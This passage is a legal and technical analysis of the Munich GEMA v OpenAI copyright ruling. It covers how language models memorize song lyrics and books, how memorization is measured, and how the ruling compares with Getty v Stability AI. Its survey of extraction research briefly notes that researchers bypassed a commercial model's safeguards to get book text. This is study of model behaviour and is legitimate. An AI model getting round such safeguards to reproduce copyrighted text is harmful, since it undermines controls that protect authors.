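GEMA would probably have won its ban anyway, since the order covers protected parts of the lyrics as well as whole texts. But the difference between a chorus and a whole song will matter when OpenAI has to tell GEMA how extensively it used the lyrics.

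### GEMA's explanation for the errors

GEMA argued that the models had memorized all nine lyrics completely and without changes. It said the missing verses and other errors arose afterwards, when the software picked tokens at random. According to GEMA, the model always calculates the same probabilities for the same input, and OpenAI chose to add the randomness later.

One unlucky pick can change the rest of a verse, because every later word depends on it. If each correct word of a 50-word verse has a probability of 0.99, about 40 of 100 attempts will contain an error, even though the correct word is always by far the most likely.

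However, GEMA also argued that memorized words often have probabilities close to 100%, so ChatGPT returns the lyrics consistently and randomness mainly affects the sentences before and after them. The two arguments are hard to reconcile, because if the probabilities were that high throughout, a wholly invented verse would be rare, yet invented text appeared in the chats for all four songs. It seems at least as likely that the models had learned some parts better than others. A chorus usually appears several times in each copy of a lyric, and people often quote a song's opening lines, so a model has more chances to learn those parts.

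OpenAI rejected GEMA's account. It said that its technology has no separate step after the model in which such errors could arise, and that probabilities are produced only when the model processes a prompt. The judges did not decide what caused the errors.

### What would have settled the question

The simplest check would have been to repeat the questions at a temperature of 0, which removes the random choice. If the missing verses of "36 Grad" had then appeared, GEMA's explanation would have been correct for that song. If the same invented verse had appeared again, random sampling could not have been the cause. OpenAI told the court that its models do not support always picking the most probable token, since this can make a model repeat itself endlessly. But it was undisputed that the programming interface allows this setting.

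Token probabilities would have been better still. The same interface can return the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each token, before temperature and sampling have any influence. Researchers often combine these values into a measure called perplexity:

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) × Σ ln pᵢ)

Here *n* is the number of tokens and pᵢ is the probability the model assigns to the i-th correct token. If every token has a probability of 0.99, the perplexity is about 1.01, which means the model predicts each token with near certainty. If every token has a probability of 0.1, the perplexity is 10, as if the model were choosing among ten equally likely tokens at every step.

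An expert could have given the models each lyric line by line and measured the perplexity of the line that followed. Values close to 1 throughout would have supported the finding that the models had memorized the complete text. Low values for the chorus and high ones for the verses would have suggested partial memorization. The expert would also have needed a comparable German lyric written after the models were trained, to see how well they predict a song they cannot have memorized. Haviv and colleagues would object, with some reason, that this method gives the models more help than an ordinary user does. But it would have shown what the weights contain, which is a separate question from what users see.

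Outsiders can get probabilities only for what the interface returns, so OpenAI was in the best position to run such a test. According to the undisputed part of the judgment, researchers can detect memorized content from perplexity and similar measures. The published reasons mention no such measurements from either side. The court issued two secrecy orders during the case, so the file may contain more than the public can read, but the court based its finding on a comparison of the lyrics with ChatGPT's answers.

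On appeal, the Munich Higher Regional Court must generally accept the facts found at first instance unless there are concrete reasons to doubt that they are correct or complete. For the four songs, OpenAI can argue that the invented verses in GEMA's own exhibits are such a reason.

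## What research says about memorized text

LG München I compared the lyrics with ChatGPT's answers, a method it borrowed from computer science, where researchers have been recovering training text from language models for years. Researchers call it extraction when someone deliberately prompts a model to obtain such text. In its findings on memorization, the court cited an experiment with the early model GPT-2, a study of models that write computer code, and Cooper and Grimmelmann's essay. Newer research broadly supports the court's approach but gives reasons for caution about short passages and about results obtained by asking many times.

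### The experiments of 2021 and 2023

Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues described the GPT-2 experiment in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2021). GPT-2, which OpenAI introduced in 2019, was far smaller than the models behind ChatGPT. The researchers used it to generate hundreds of thousands of texts and ranked them by signs of memorization. One sign was low perplexity, which means the model predicted the wording easily. Another was a large gap in perplexity between GPT-2 and a smaller model, because a text that only the larger model predicts easily has probably been memorized. The researchers checked 1,800 of the highest-ranked texts against the web and, with OpenAI's help, the training data. They confirmed 604 as memorized training text, including news reports, software licences and people's contact details.

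The researchers had picked pieces that looked suspicious, so the fact that a third of them were memorized does not mean that GPT-2 had memorized a third of its training data. The court cited the study only to show that a model can contain training text and reproduce it, and the study is good evidence for that. On the causes, the judges relied on *Unveiling Memorization in Code Models* (Yang, Zhao and colleagues, 2024). They took from it that memorization occurs mainly in large models and that researchers suspect repetition in the training data is the main reason.

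*Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023) describes the best-known experiment on ChatGPT itself. The court's findings on memorization do not include it. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested GPT-3.5-turbo, which then ran the free version of ChatGPT. OpenAI had not published the training data, so they gathered about nine terabytes of text, mostly from the web, as a substitute. They counted an output as memorized only if at least 50 tokens in a row matched something in this collection. With about $200 worth of queries, they obtained more than 10,000 different memorized passages. The result shows that the model had memorized a lot of text, but it does not show how often the public saw any of it, because the prompts were nothing like ordinary questions.

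### From matching text to measuring probability

In the standard test, a researcher takes a passage from the training data, gives the model the first 50 tokens and checks whether it continues with exactly the next 50. But a model that samples its tokens at random may pass on one attempt and fail on the next, so newer studies measure how likely it is to pass.

Anyone who has the model's weights can calculate this without generating any text, by multiplying the probabilities of the correct tokens as in the example of the "36 Grad" chorus. The product, *p*, is the chance that a single attempt returns the whole passage. It is closely related to perplexity. For a passage of *m* tokens:

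p = perplexity^(−m)

A 50-token passage with a perplexity of 1.06 has a *p* of about 5%. At a perplexity of 1.2, the model still predicts the text very well, but *p* falls to about 0.01%. Perplexity is an average over tokens, so it can be very low even for a passage that the model would almost never recite in full.

In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) tested models whose weights anyone can download. Given the preceding lines, one of Meta's early Llama models had about a 35% chance of producing a 50-token passage from *The Great Gatsby*, so a user would need fewer than three attempts on average. They also tested a novel published in 2025, after Meta had trained the models. Apart from the copyright notice and some popular quotations, the most probable passage had a chance of about one in 10 quadrillion.

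### What fifty attempts can show

A tester who does not have the weights can only ask repeatedly. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, it fails with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance of at least one success is therefore:

P(at least once) = 1 − (1 − p)^n

With *p* = 0.05 and *n* = 50, the chance that every attempt fails is 0.95^50, or about 0.08. A lawyer who asks 50 times and files the best answer therefore has about a 92% chance of getting the passage at least once, even though 19 of 20 users who asked once would not see it. When *The New York Times* sued OpenAI over articles that GPT-4 had reproduced, OpenAI suggested in a statement that Cooper and Grimmelmann quote that the newspaper had perhaps "cherry-picked their examples from many attempts".

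Even if that is what happened, the model may well have memorized the text. To have a 5% chance (*p*) of producing a 50-token passage, a model must give the correct tokens an average probability of about 94%. For an unseen novel, the chance is one in 10 quadrillion, and selecting the best of fifty attempts cannot account for so large a difference.

A single screenshot cannot show how often users receive the text. In fifty attempts, a passage that appears in 5% of answers will very probably appear at least once, and so will one that appears in 90%. The number of successes would distinguish the two, since a tester should expect two or three in the first case and about 45 in the second. GEMA's evidence, as the judgment reports it, does not include this count.

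Failed attempts are weak evidence too. If *p* is 1%, about 60 of every 100 testers who ask fifty times will never see the passage. But if 100,000 people each ask once, about 1,000 will see it. So a developer that tests a song fifty times without seeing the passage cannot conclude that its customers won't see it.

The formula assumes that every attempt uses the same question in a new chat. GEMA's lawyers used several questions, two models and follow-up requests within one chat, each with its own *p*. A useful record would list every attempt, including failed ones, by question and model.

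### Comparing with text the model has never seen

A high *p* can have causes other than memorization. A chatbot will repeat almost any paragraph the user pastes in and asks it to repeat, and a capable model can guess the end of many ordinary sentences. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, therefore argue that a tester must run the same procedure on similar text that the model cannot have seen. The results show how well the model does by copying from the prompt or predicting well, and only a result clearly above that level is evidence of memorization.

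They illustrate the problem using a famous saying by the ice hockey player Wayne Gretzky. An earlier study had searched for a short prompt that would make a model produce the saying, and treated success as a sign of memorization. When they repeated the search, it worked for Gretzky's saying, but also for a remark that a basketball player made in 2026, long after the model's training had ended. The model may still have memorized Gretzky's words, but this procedure cannot show that it did.

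Their larger test used OLMo 2, a model whose training data is public. They took 5,000 passages from Wikipedia articles in that data and 5,000 from articles dated 2024, after the data ends. When the test required only 10 matching tokens, the model completed 7.54% of the old passages and 1.84% of the new ones, so about a quarter of the apparent memorization could have been ordinary prediction. At 50 tokens, the rates were 0.74% and 0.04%, and the 0.04% came from a single passage that turned out to be in the training data.

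They turn the comparison into a formal test. A tester measures *N* unseen texts, counts how many score at least as high as the text in question, and calculates:

(1 + number of unseen texts scoring at least as high) / (N + 1)

The result limits how often the test will wrongly call a text memorized, provided that the unseen texts are a fair match. With only one new song for comparison, the result can never fall below one half. To keep the error rate to 1%, an expert would need at least 99 new songs, all less predictable to the model than "Bochum". This would be feasible for an appeal over nine famous lyrics, though finding songs that match them well in style and length would take some work.

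### How much of a book models reproduce

The most detailed measurements concern books. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues tested 14 open-weight models on 200 books. The models date from 2024 or earlier, around the same time as GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The books came from Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 pirated books that several developers used for training. The researchers moved through each book ten characters at a time, calculated *p* for each 50-token stretch given the 50 tokens before it, and measured how much of the book lay in stretches where *p* exceeded a chosen threshold.

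The table compares the first Harry Potter novel with *Sandman Slim*, a fantasy novel by Richard Kadrey, who has sued Meta. Both books were in the training data of all three models.

| Model | Harry Potter, *p* of at least 1% | Harry Potter, *p* of at least 50% | *Sandman Slim*, *p* of at least 1% | *Sandman Slim*, *p* of at least 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.89% | 43.26% | 0.38% | 0.12% |
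| Llama 1 65B | 25.48% | 4.40% | 0.27% | 0.10% |
| Pythia 12B | 0.40% | 0.08% | 0.34% | 0.26% |

Llama 3.1 70B reproduced nearly all of the 304-page Harry Potter novel from its first few words, with a similarity score of 0.992, where 1 is a perfect match. Lemley and Cooper report that when the researchers tried the same with *Sandman Slim*, the model produced new prose in a suitable style, with the right names for the hero. It had learned something about that book without memorizing its text, and the same appears to be true of most of the 200 books.

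Average rates hide how much memorization varies between works. Llama 3.1 70B had memorized only about 0.6% of randomly chosen stretches from Books3, but almost all of George Orwell's *1984*. In Munich, OpenAI called regurgitation a "rare bug", while GEMA said that memorization affected at least 1% of the training data. Both descriptions could be accurate, but neither helps determine whether GPT-4 contained the lyrics of "Junge".

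The amount of memorized text also depends on the threshold researchers choose. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues matched each of four books with a newer one by the same author that Llama 3.1 70B could not have seen. They took the highest *p* in the newer book, excluding quotations from older works, as the limit of what the model could achieve by prediction alone. These limits ranged from 10⁻²⁷ to 10⁻²¹ after rounding up. By this standard, the model had memorized 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, 53.3% of *The Hunger Games* and effectively none of *Killer Instinct*.

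Nobody could obtain most of that text by asking for it. A passage with a *p* of 10⁻²¹ needs about 3 × 10²¹ attempts for a 95% chance of appearing once. At a thousand attempts per second, that would take nearly seven times the age of the universe. If a tester is limited to 100,000 attempts per passage, the expected share of *The Da Vinci Code* recovered falls to 12.3%, or 18.7% if each passage may differ by up to five tokens. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues therefore propose calling text extractable only if it passes the comparison and appears within a realistic number of attempts.

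Commercial models are harder to measure because their developers keep the weights private and add filters. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues tested four of them in *Extracting Books from Production Language Models* (2026). Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 3 reproduced about 77% and 70% of the first Harry Potter novel nearly word for word, even though the researchers bypassed no safeguards. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 reproduced only about 4% before it refused to continue, even after the researchers bypassed its safeguards, so the low figure may reflect its refusals more than how much of the book it memorized.

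None of these studies measured song lyrics, so any conclusion about songs has to be inferred from the factors that make a model memorize some texts and not others.

### Size and repetition

Larger models memorize more. *Copyright Violations and Large Language Models* (Karamolegkou, Li and colleagues, 2023) found that the amount of copyrighted text a model could reproduce rose roughly in line with its size. Models with fewer than 60 billion parameters returned under 50 words of a book on average. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues criticize this study for relying on short matches without a comparison, so its exact figures deserve little weight. The 200-book study, which used a stricter method, found the same trend.

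Besides model size, developers' choices about data and training evidently make a large difference to how much a model memorizes. At the 50% threshold, the smaller Pythia had memorized slightly more of *Sandman Slim* than Llama 3.1 70B had. Among three models of about 70 billion parameters, Llama 3.1 had memorized about 49% of Paulo Coelho's novel *The Alchemist*, compared with 6% for Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 and 4% for DeepSeek's first model. Newer Llama versions generally memorized more than older ones of similar size.

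The other main cause is repetition. Researchers cannot fully separate its effect from other influences by studying finished models, because a text that appears often on the web may also be unusual in other ways. In *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, Huang, Yang and Potts (2024) ran a controlled experiment in which they continued training partly trained Pythia models and inserted passages into the data. The models memorized a passage word for word only after many repetitions. Models taken from later in the original training, which were presumably better at language in general, were more likely to memorize the passages, even when these looked unlike the rest of the data.

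*ParaPO* (2025), a paper on training models to repeat less memorized text, summarizes earlier research in the same way and adds that memorization is stronger in factual tasks than in reasoning tasks. A request for song lyrics is much closer to a factual task.

Repetition can also lead a model to memorize single passages within a book. The seven largest models in the 200-book study had all memorized the same two parts of Toni Morrison's *Beloved*, both of which contain lines that many websites quote. Microsoft did not train Phi 4 on whole copyrighted books, but the model still reproduced passages from a book by Ta-Nehisi Coates. Those passages were quotations, including verses from the King James Bible and part of a speech by Barack Obama, which the model had presumably learned from other sources.

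Well-known lyrics fit this pattern closely because they are short and appear on many websites in nearly the same wording. The quotations from *Beloved* also support the explanation that GPT-4 and GPT-4o learned choruses better than verses because choruses occurred more often in the training data.

### Does extraction show that the text is in the model?

Cooper and Grimmelmann argue that a model that has memorized a text contains a copy of it. They count a text as memorized if a substantial portion can be reconstructed from the model by any means, not only by asking a chatbot for it. The writer Ted Chiang called ChatGPT a blurry JPEG of the web, meaning a compressed picture that has lost its detail. Cooper and Grimmelmann reply that the loss is uneven, because a model keeps only general patterns from most texts but retains some passages in enough detail to reproduce them.

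Haviv and colleagues accept that models contain information about their training data, but they deny that a successful reconstruction shows that the model holds a copy. One of their reasons is that testers often help the model. They compare this with experiments in which software reconstructs pictures from scans of a viewer's brain. The scans contain information about the picture, but the software fills in much of the rest from what it has learned about pictures in general, and few people would say that the brain contains a copy.

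Their other reason is that extracting memorized text is, in their view, closer to recovering a deleted file with special tools than to opening a document. They argue that an MP3 file counts as a copy of a song because standard software plays it back exactly. An encrypted file that nobody has the key to holds just as much information, but arguably is not a copy.

Other researchers go further and doubt that extraction is evidence of memorization at all, since models sometimes complete texts that do not appear verbatim in their training data. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues reply that these researchers overlooked near-duplicates, slightly different versions of the same text that the models had seen. They add that a comparison with truly unseen text would have dealt with the problem anyway. This reply seems right to the extent that the unseen text is comparable to the text being tested.

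The same comparison also rebuts much of Haviv and colleagues' first argument. If the method's successes came mostly from the prompt or from general knowledge of the language, it would succeed about as often with text the model had never seen. The comparison doesn't rebut the second argument, because no measurement can establish what should count as a copy.

### Famous songs and obscure ones

Cooper and Grimmelmann's position is weakest for very short texts. The court relied on only 15 words for "Männer", compared with 74 from "Über den Wolken", and 15 words is much closer to the 10-token test, which produced many false positives. Lyrics are also easier to guess than a novel because they rhyme and repeat. However, the Wikipedia test gave the model 50 tokens of the real article to continue, while GEMA's lawyers gave it little more than a title. The test's error rate therefore doesn't automatically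 apply to GEMA's prompts, and nobody has published a rate for German songs.

Haviv and colleagues warn that some apparent memorization only reflects text that occurs very frequently. This is a fair point about stock phrases, but it matters less for famous lyrics, because a chorus occurs frequently when people copy it from one author. It may be impossible to tell which website GPT-4 learned the words of "Bochum" from, but Herbert Grönemeyer wrote them whichever site it was.

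Haviv and colleagues' argument about retrieval also fits famous lyrics badly. Someone who asks for the chorus of "36 Grad" is using the chatbot as its makers intended, which makes ChatGPT the standard software for reading the model, much as a music player is for an MP3 file. ChatGPT does this poorly, since all nine answers contained changes, but how reliably it returns a given passage depends on *p*. A chorus with a *p* of 90% is not much like an encrypted file. Haviv and colleagues are more convincing about a page of *The Da Vinci Code* with a *p* of 10⁻²⁰, which does resemble one because the information has no practical use as text.

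So the two camps mostly agree about the songs GEMA chose, or at least about the passages that ChatGPT reproduced correctly. They would disagree far more about the rest of GEMA's repertoire. Most songs are much less well known than "Atemlos", and the book studies suggest that a model trained on an obscure lyric a few times usually cannot recite it. The model may have memorized a line or two, or it may assign the lyric a probability that is measurably higher than expected but still too low for it to produce the text on request. GEMA would need to test such songs one at a time, and would probably find nothing for many of them.

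## Deciding whether memorized text is a copy

After finding that GPT-4 and GPT-4o had memorized the lyrics, the court had to decide whether a memorized lyric is legally a copy. GEMA's main claim was that the weights themselves were reproductions of the nine songs. A week before the Munich ruling, the High Court in London had ruled that an image generator's weights were not an "infringing copy" of the pictures used to train it.

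### The legal test

Article 2 of the InfoSoc Directive covers reproduction "by any means and in any form", whether temporary or permanent. Neither the directive nor the German Copyright Act defines a copy more closely, so German courts use a formula that the Federal Court of Justice repeated in October 2024. Under that formula, a reproduction is any physical fixation of a work that is suitable for making the work perceptible to the human senses, directly or indirectly. This includes a printed page, which people can read directly, and a vinyl record, which they need a machine to hear.

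Courts read both parts broadly. Scanning a printed book, shrinking a photograph to a thumbnail and saving a song as an MP3 file all make copies, even though each result differs from the original. A copy can also be temporary. The EU Court of Justice has held that the reproduction right can extend to fragments of a broadcast that pass through a satellite decoder's memory.

### OpenAI's argument

OpenAI accepted that the lyrics had helped to shape the weights, but denied that any weight or group of weights embodied them or any other particular sequence of words. Every training text adjusts the same weights, so they reflect what the model has learned from the whole training set. OpenAI argued that in all earlier technologies, someone could identify the data that embodied a work, even if the data lay in fragments. An engineer can find the scattered sectors of a hard disk that hold a file, but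 nobody can find the weights in GPT-4 that hold the lyrics of "Bochum".

GEMA argued that the lyrics are fixed in the probabilities that link one token to the next. OpenAI replied that the model does not contain these probabilities, which arise only when the network processes a prompt and vary with the prompt. It said that the model then generates its answer step by step, and that even OpenAI does not know what the answer will be until it is complete. It also said that nothing in the model defines a repeatable procedure for playing back the lyrics. According to OpenAI, a model does not look up stored texts as a database does, and a correct output may simply result from statistical training on large amounts of text.

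As a description of the technology, most of this is accurate. The dispute was over whether any of it matters in law.

### The court's answer

The judges considered it irrelevant that the lyrics were fixed only as probability values, because the directive covers copies in any form. They found it enough that training had enabled the model to generate probable sequences of tokens that recognizably reproduce the lyrics. They pointed to MP3 files, which are copies of recordings even though the format discards the parts people cannot hear and stores the rest in far less space.

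The judges used another comparison to address the lack of a separate data record for each lyric. An ordinary JPEG file stores a picture from top to bottom, while a progressive JPEG stores a rough version of the whole picture and then adds detail in several passes. Information about any one spot is therefore scattered through the progressive file, but nobody doubts that the file is a copy of the picture. The judges concluded that a lyric split up among a model's parameters can likewise be a copy, since all the parameters are in the model.

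Some scholars had argued from EU case law that a copy must be separable from its surroundings. The judges traced this idea to *Levola Hengelo*, a 2018 case about the taste of a spreadable cheese. The EU Court had refused to treat the taste as a work because taste depends on subjective and changeable sensations, so nobody can identify it precisely. The Munich judges replied that the case concerns what counts as a work, not what counts as a copy. They were right, and anyone can identify the words of "Über den Wolken" precisely, wherever a copy of them may be.

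The court readily found that the second part of the test was met, because GEMA's lawyers had made the lyrics perceptible with a chatbot, a screen and a few simple questions. OpenAI wanted the court to require "repeatable playback", a phrase in section 16(2) of the German Act. The judges answered that the legislature had added that provision in 1965 only to make clear that records, tapes and films were covered. They added that GEMA had in any case recorded further answers for every song.

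### Why the court did not say how memorization works

The judges expressly left open how a model memorizes a text. They also said it made no difference whether one speaks of storing and copying or, like OpenAI, of parameters that reflect what the model has learned. It was enough for them that the lyrics were in the model in a form from which they could be reproduced.

The test for a copy does not depend on the technology, so a court can recognize a tape as a copy without understanding magnetism. Likewise, a claimant does not have to explain how a model memorizes lyrics. If that were required, no claimant could ever win, because nobody fully understands the mechanism.

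The court's reasoning uses one set of screenshots of ChatGPT's answers to prove both that people can perceive the lyrics and that the lyrics are fixed in the weights. If an answer always proves both, the requirement of a physical fixation no longer excludes much. A singer who knows "Atemlos" by heart can also reproduce it on request, but lawyers do not treat the singer's brain as a copy. Weights differ from a brain because they are a computer file, which people can duplicate, sell and send abroad. The court could have relied on that difference but did not discuss it.

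### Do the comparisons hold?

The MP3 comparison is a good answer to OpenAI's point about timing. An MP3 file contains numbers that describe the sound, and a decoder calculates the sound wave from them each time someone plays the file. Software likewise calculates the pixels of a compressed picture each time someone opens it. If a copy had to contain the work in its final form before anyone used it, most digital music files would not be copies.

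A language model does need something that an MP3 decoder does not, namely a prompt. So it is fair to ask whether the lyrics come from the prompt or from the weights. Information theory offers a way to measure this. If a model gives a text the probability *P*, the number of further bits needed to specify that text is:

bits = −log₂ P

With the invented probabilities from the earlier example, specifying the 25-word chorus of "36 Grad" takes about 83 bits for a model that has learned German but not this song and gives each right word a probability of 0.1. It takes less than half a bit for a model that gives each right word a probability of 0.99. Both models receive the same question, so the difference must come from their weights. The weights contain that information before anyone types a prompt, although the model computes the probabilities only afterward.

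Reliability is a harder problem for the comparison. An MP3 decoder produces the same sound from the same file every time, whereas all nine of ChatGPT's main answers departed from the lyrics. If random sampling caused the errors, the lyrics may be intact in the weights, just as a CD remains a copy if the player skips. But the court did not decide what caused the errors. The comparison therefore works for the chorus of "36 Grad", which ChatGPT returned correctly, but not for the first verse, which ChatGPT invented.

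The JPEG comparison has a different weakness. All the bits of a progressive JPEG file, however scattered, belong to one picture, whereas a weight in GPT-4 affects how the model handles "Bochum" and countless other texts. A closer comparison would be an archive that compresses many documents together and stores each shared phrase only once. A shared phrase belongs to no single document, but the archive still contains every document. Even this comparison is imperfect, because the archive returns each document exactly, while a language model does so only for some passages.

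The comparisons support the court's result for text that the model reliably returns, but they don't show how reliably it must do so. GEMA had argued that "a certain probability" should suffice, and the judges set no figure. The judges also said that a copy can exist even if perceiving it takes special knowledge, such as full access to the model's parameters. Taken literally, that could include passages that researchers can detect in the weights but that no user would realistically obtain by prompting the model.

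### The academic debate

German legal scholars were divided before the ruling. The court suggested that they disagreed partly because they assumed different facts. Some had in mind models that only extract patterns, and others had in mind models that retain whole texts. The court relied on the scholars who assumed that models retain whole texts. Pesch and Böhme, writing in 2023, supplied the JPEG comparison and the point about special knowledge. Von Welser considered it irrelevant that the fixation consists of probabilities. Sesing-Wagenpfeil argued in 2024 that training can mark out a path through the model strongly enough to describe a work's protected wording. He added that a work that is hard to perceive may not be publicly accessible, but that the right of reproduction does not require public access.

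On the other side, Leistner and Antoine cite EU case law to argue that a copy must be separable, a requirement the judges rejected. Raue, in a leading commentary on the German Copyright Act, disagrees with Pesch and Böhme about copies that only someone with special knowledge can perceive. Peukert objects, much as OpenAI did, that the output is not fixed until the model generates it.

American law has a similar test. The US Copyright Act defines copies as material objects in which a work is fixed by any method, including methods invented later, and from which people can perceive or reproduce it, directly or with a machine. Model weights easily meet the requirement that the fixation last for more than a transitory period. Cooper and Grimmelmann's view that a model contains a copy of whatever it has memorized fits this definition well. Haviv and colleagues compare extraction to recovering a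 deleted file, and do not think extraction proves that there is a copy.

Raue's narrower view seems preferable for memorized passages that nobody can retrieve in practice. The right of reproduction exists so that authors can control the use of their works, and such passages do not compete with any sale or licence.

### Getty Images v Stability AI

In the English case, the picture agency Getty Images sued Stability AI, the developer of the image generator Stable Diffusion. Much like GEMA, Getty initially claimed that Stability had copied millions of its pictures for training and that the generator's output reproduced them. It abandoned both claims at the end of the trial. According to the law firm Wiggin's (2025) account of the judgment, Getty dropped the training claim because it had no evidence that training took place in the United Kingdom. It dropped the output claim because Stability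 had blocked the prompts that produced the disputed pictures, which already gave Getty most of what it could have won on that claim.

That left a claim of secondary infringement, which concerns dealing in copies that already exist. Sections 22 and 23 of the UK's Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 forbid importing, selling or distributing an article that is an infringing copy, if the person knows or has reason to believe that it is one. Under section 27(3), an imported article counts as an infringing copy if making it in the United Kingdom would have infringed copyright. Getty said that the weights were such an article because Stability's servers had stored copies of the pictures during training, so making the weights in Britain would have been unlawful. On Getty's reading, the finished weights could be an infringing copy even if they contained none of the pictures.

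Mrs Justice Joanna Smith agreed with Getty on one point, holding that an electronic copy in cloud storage can be an "article", although Parliament in 1988 could only have been thinking of media such as floppy disks and magnetic tape. Stability had argued that an article must be a tangible object, which would have excluded anything people download. The judge found support in *Austro-Mechana*, an EU ruling on cloud storage that the Munich court also cited.

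But Mrs Justice Smith also held that an infringing copy has to be a copy. Getty relied on *Sony v Ball*, a 2004 case about memory chips that held copied data for a fraction of a second. The judge treated such a chip as an infringing copy, but only while the data was in it. Mrs Justice Smith dismissed the copyright claim because Stable Diffusion's weights had never held a copy and were "purely the product of the patterns and features" learned in training. Getty won a small part of its case, on trade marks, because earlier versions of Stable Diffusion had generated pictures with its watermarks.

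The evidence included a comparison of file sizes. One training dataset took up about 220 terabytes, while the weights of the early versions of Stable Diffusion took up 3.44 gigabytes, about 64,000 times less. An expert witness, Professor Brox, concluded that the weights cannot store all the training images. This is convincing, but it does not rule out that they store some, and the experts on both sides agreed that Stable Diffusion can produce images nearly identical to images in its training data. Song lyrics also take up very little space. Nine lyrics of 1,500 characters each would take up about 14 kilobytes, or 0.0004% of a 3.44-gigabyte file.

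On 16 December 2025, the judge gave Getty permission to appeal on all its grounds. In her decision, *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd* (High Court of Justice, 2025), she called the issue "a pure question of law" on which reasonable lawyers may differ. She also insisted that the order say Getty had pursued its original claims up to closing submissions and then abandoned them, so that nobody could later suggest the court had ruled on them. Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions* announced the Court of Appeal hearing in 2026. The High Court's reading of "infringing copy" stands unless the Court of Appeal reverses it.

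### Do Munich and London contradict each other?

The Munich court and the court in the Getty case reached opposite results, but they were answering different questions. Many readers have nonetheless thought the rulings conflict. *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026), an article in the British journalists' union magazine The Freelance, says that the Munich court "directly contradicted" the Getty ruling when it later applied the same view of memorization to Suno.

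| | GEMA v OpenAI | Getty v Stability AI |
|---|---|---|
| Claimant's position on the weights | They contain the nine lyrics | They contain no copy, but making them involved copying |
| Evidence that the model had memorized the claimant's works | Recorded answers for all nine lyrics | None |
| Question for the court | Is a memorized lyric a reproduction? | Can weights that never held a copy be an "infringing copy"? |
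| Answer | Yes | No |

The Munich and Getty rulings conflict mainly because the parties argued different things. Getty did not claim that the weights contained its pictures, and the judge noted that there was no evidence that the model had memorized any of them. Her statement that the weights store no copies therefore rests on a point the parties agreed on, and a later court could find otherwise about another model without disagreeing with her on the law.

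The two courts are closer on the law than their results suggest. Both held that a copy can take any technical form, and both asked whether the work was in the weights. Under section 17 of the British Act, copying includes "storing the work in any medium by electronic means". A songwriter who proved in London what GEMA proved in Munich could therefore argue, without relying on the import rules, that anyone who downloads the weights in Britain is copying the song. The London judge described weights as learned patterns, which resembles OpenAI's argument, and a developer would certainly quote her. But she did not have to decide whether patterns that can reproduce a whole chorus are also a copy of it.

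If Getty wins its appeal, English law will go further than the Munich ruling. The Munich court found infringement only for works that the model had memorized. On Getty's interpretation, imported weights would be an infringing copy of every protected work that the developer had copied without permission to train the model, including works that left no recoverable trace. GEMA could then sue in London over obscure songs for which it probably could not prove memorization in Munich. It would still have to show that the importer or distributor knew, or had reason to believe, that the weights were an infringing copy.

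### What follows for hosting and downloading models

If a model's weights are copies of the lyrics, storing them is a reproduction even if no one asks the model for a song. A company that runs a large model normally keeps its weights on many machines and loads them into working memory, which makes further copies. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4 from ChatGPT in Germany in April 2025, which stopped that model from answering German users, but the reproduction would end only if no copy of the weights remained on a server covered by German law.

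Filters also lose much of their value as a defence. Blocking prompts largely ended Getty's claim about the pictures that Stable Diffusion generated, but even a perfect filter on ChatGPT would not have affected GEMA's claim about the weights. Liability for answers alone is much easier for a developer to manage, because the developer can change what the public sees while keeping the same weights. Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion* reports that an adviser to the EU Court of Justice has suggested that Google could be liable in this way for infringing answers from its Gemini models.

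The consequences are most severe for open-weight models, which anyone can download. A person who puts such a model online for users in Germany would be making every work it has memorized available to the public, and each user who downloads it there would make another copy. By the Munich court's reasoning, a German university with Llama 3.1 70B on its servers also has a copy of the first Harry Potter novel, which that model can reproduce almost in full, and needs either permission or an exception. The university may not know the novel is there, but German law allows an injunction even against an infringer who is not at fault, although damages require intent or negligence.

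Developers can switch off a hosted model, but they cannot recall weights that other people have downloaded. Mrs Justice Smith found that people in the UK had downloaded versions of Stable Diffusion many times, perhaps millions. If the weights had been infringing copies, she would have held Stability responsible for distributing most of these versions through Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

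She reached a different conclusion about DreamStudio, Stability's own web service. It ran on servers outside the United Kingdom, so users never received a copy of the model and nothing was imported. Taylor Wessing (2026), another law firm, observes that this would presumably give Stability a way around the law even if Getty wins on appeal. Germany could have the same gap, because the German Copyright Act applies to acts in Germany. The Munich court considered what the weights contain, not where the servers are, when it explained why the weights are reproductions. Its Suno ruling may narrow the gap, since The Freelance reports that the ruling also treats offering a model as communication to the public.

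The operator of an ordinary database could delete the entry for "Männer" and keep everything else. A language model has no separate record for each lyric, which was OpenAI's main reason for denying that the weights contain copies. This also makes a copy much harder to remove once a court has found one, and OpenAI told the court that current research offers no way to make a model unlearn a particular text.

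## Testing the text and data mining exception

The court found copies of the lyrics in GPT-4 and GPT-4o, but OpenAI would not be liable for them if an exception to copyright applied. OpenAI relied mainly on the exception for text and data mining, in section 44b of the German Act and Article 4 of the 2019 directive. The court's decision on this exception matters beyond the nine songs, because developers who train models on web pages in Europe without a licence generally depend on it.

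### What the exception permits

Text and data mining is the automated analysis of digital works to obtain information, especially about patterns, trends and correlations. A linguist might run software over a million newspaper articles to find out when a new word spread. The analysis doesn't require permission, because copyright protects an author's creative expression, not the facts or patterns in a text. But a computer normally has to copy a text to analyse it, and that copy would otherwise require permission, even if no human ever read it. Article 4 permits copies of lawfully accessible works "for the purposes of text and data mining".

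Both companies and universities can use the exception without paying. They must delete the copies once they no longer need them for the analysis. Rightholders can opt out, but under section 44b an opt-out for works available online is valid only if it is machine-readable, so that a crawler (a program that collects web pages) can detect it. A separate exception, in Article 3 of the directive and section 60d of the German Act, covers mining by research organisations, and rightholders cannot opt out of it.

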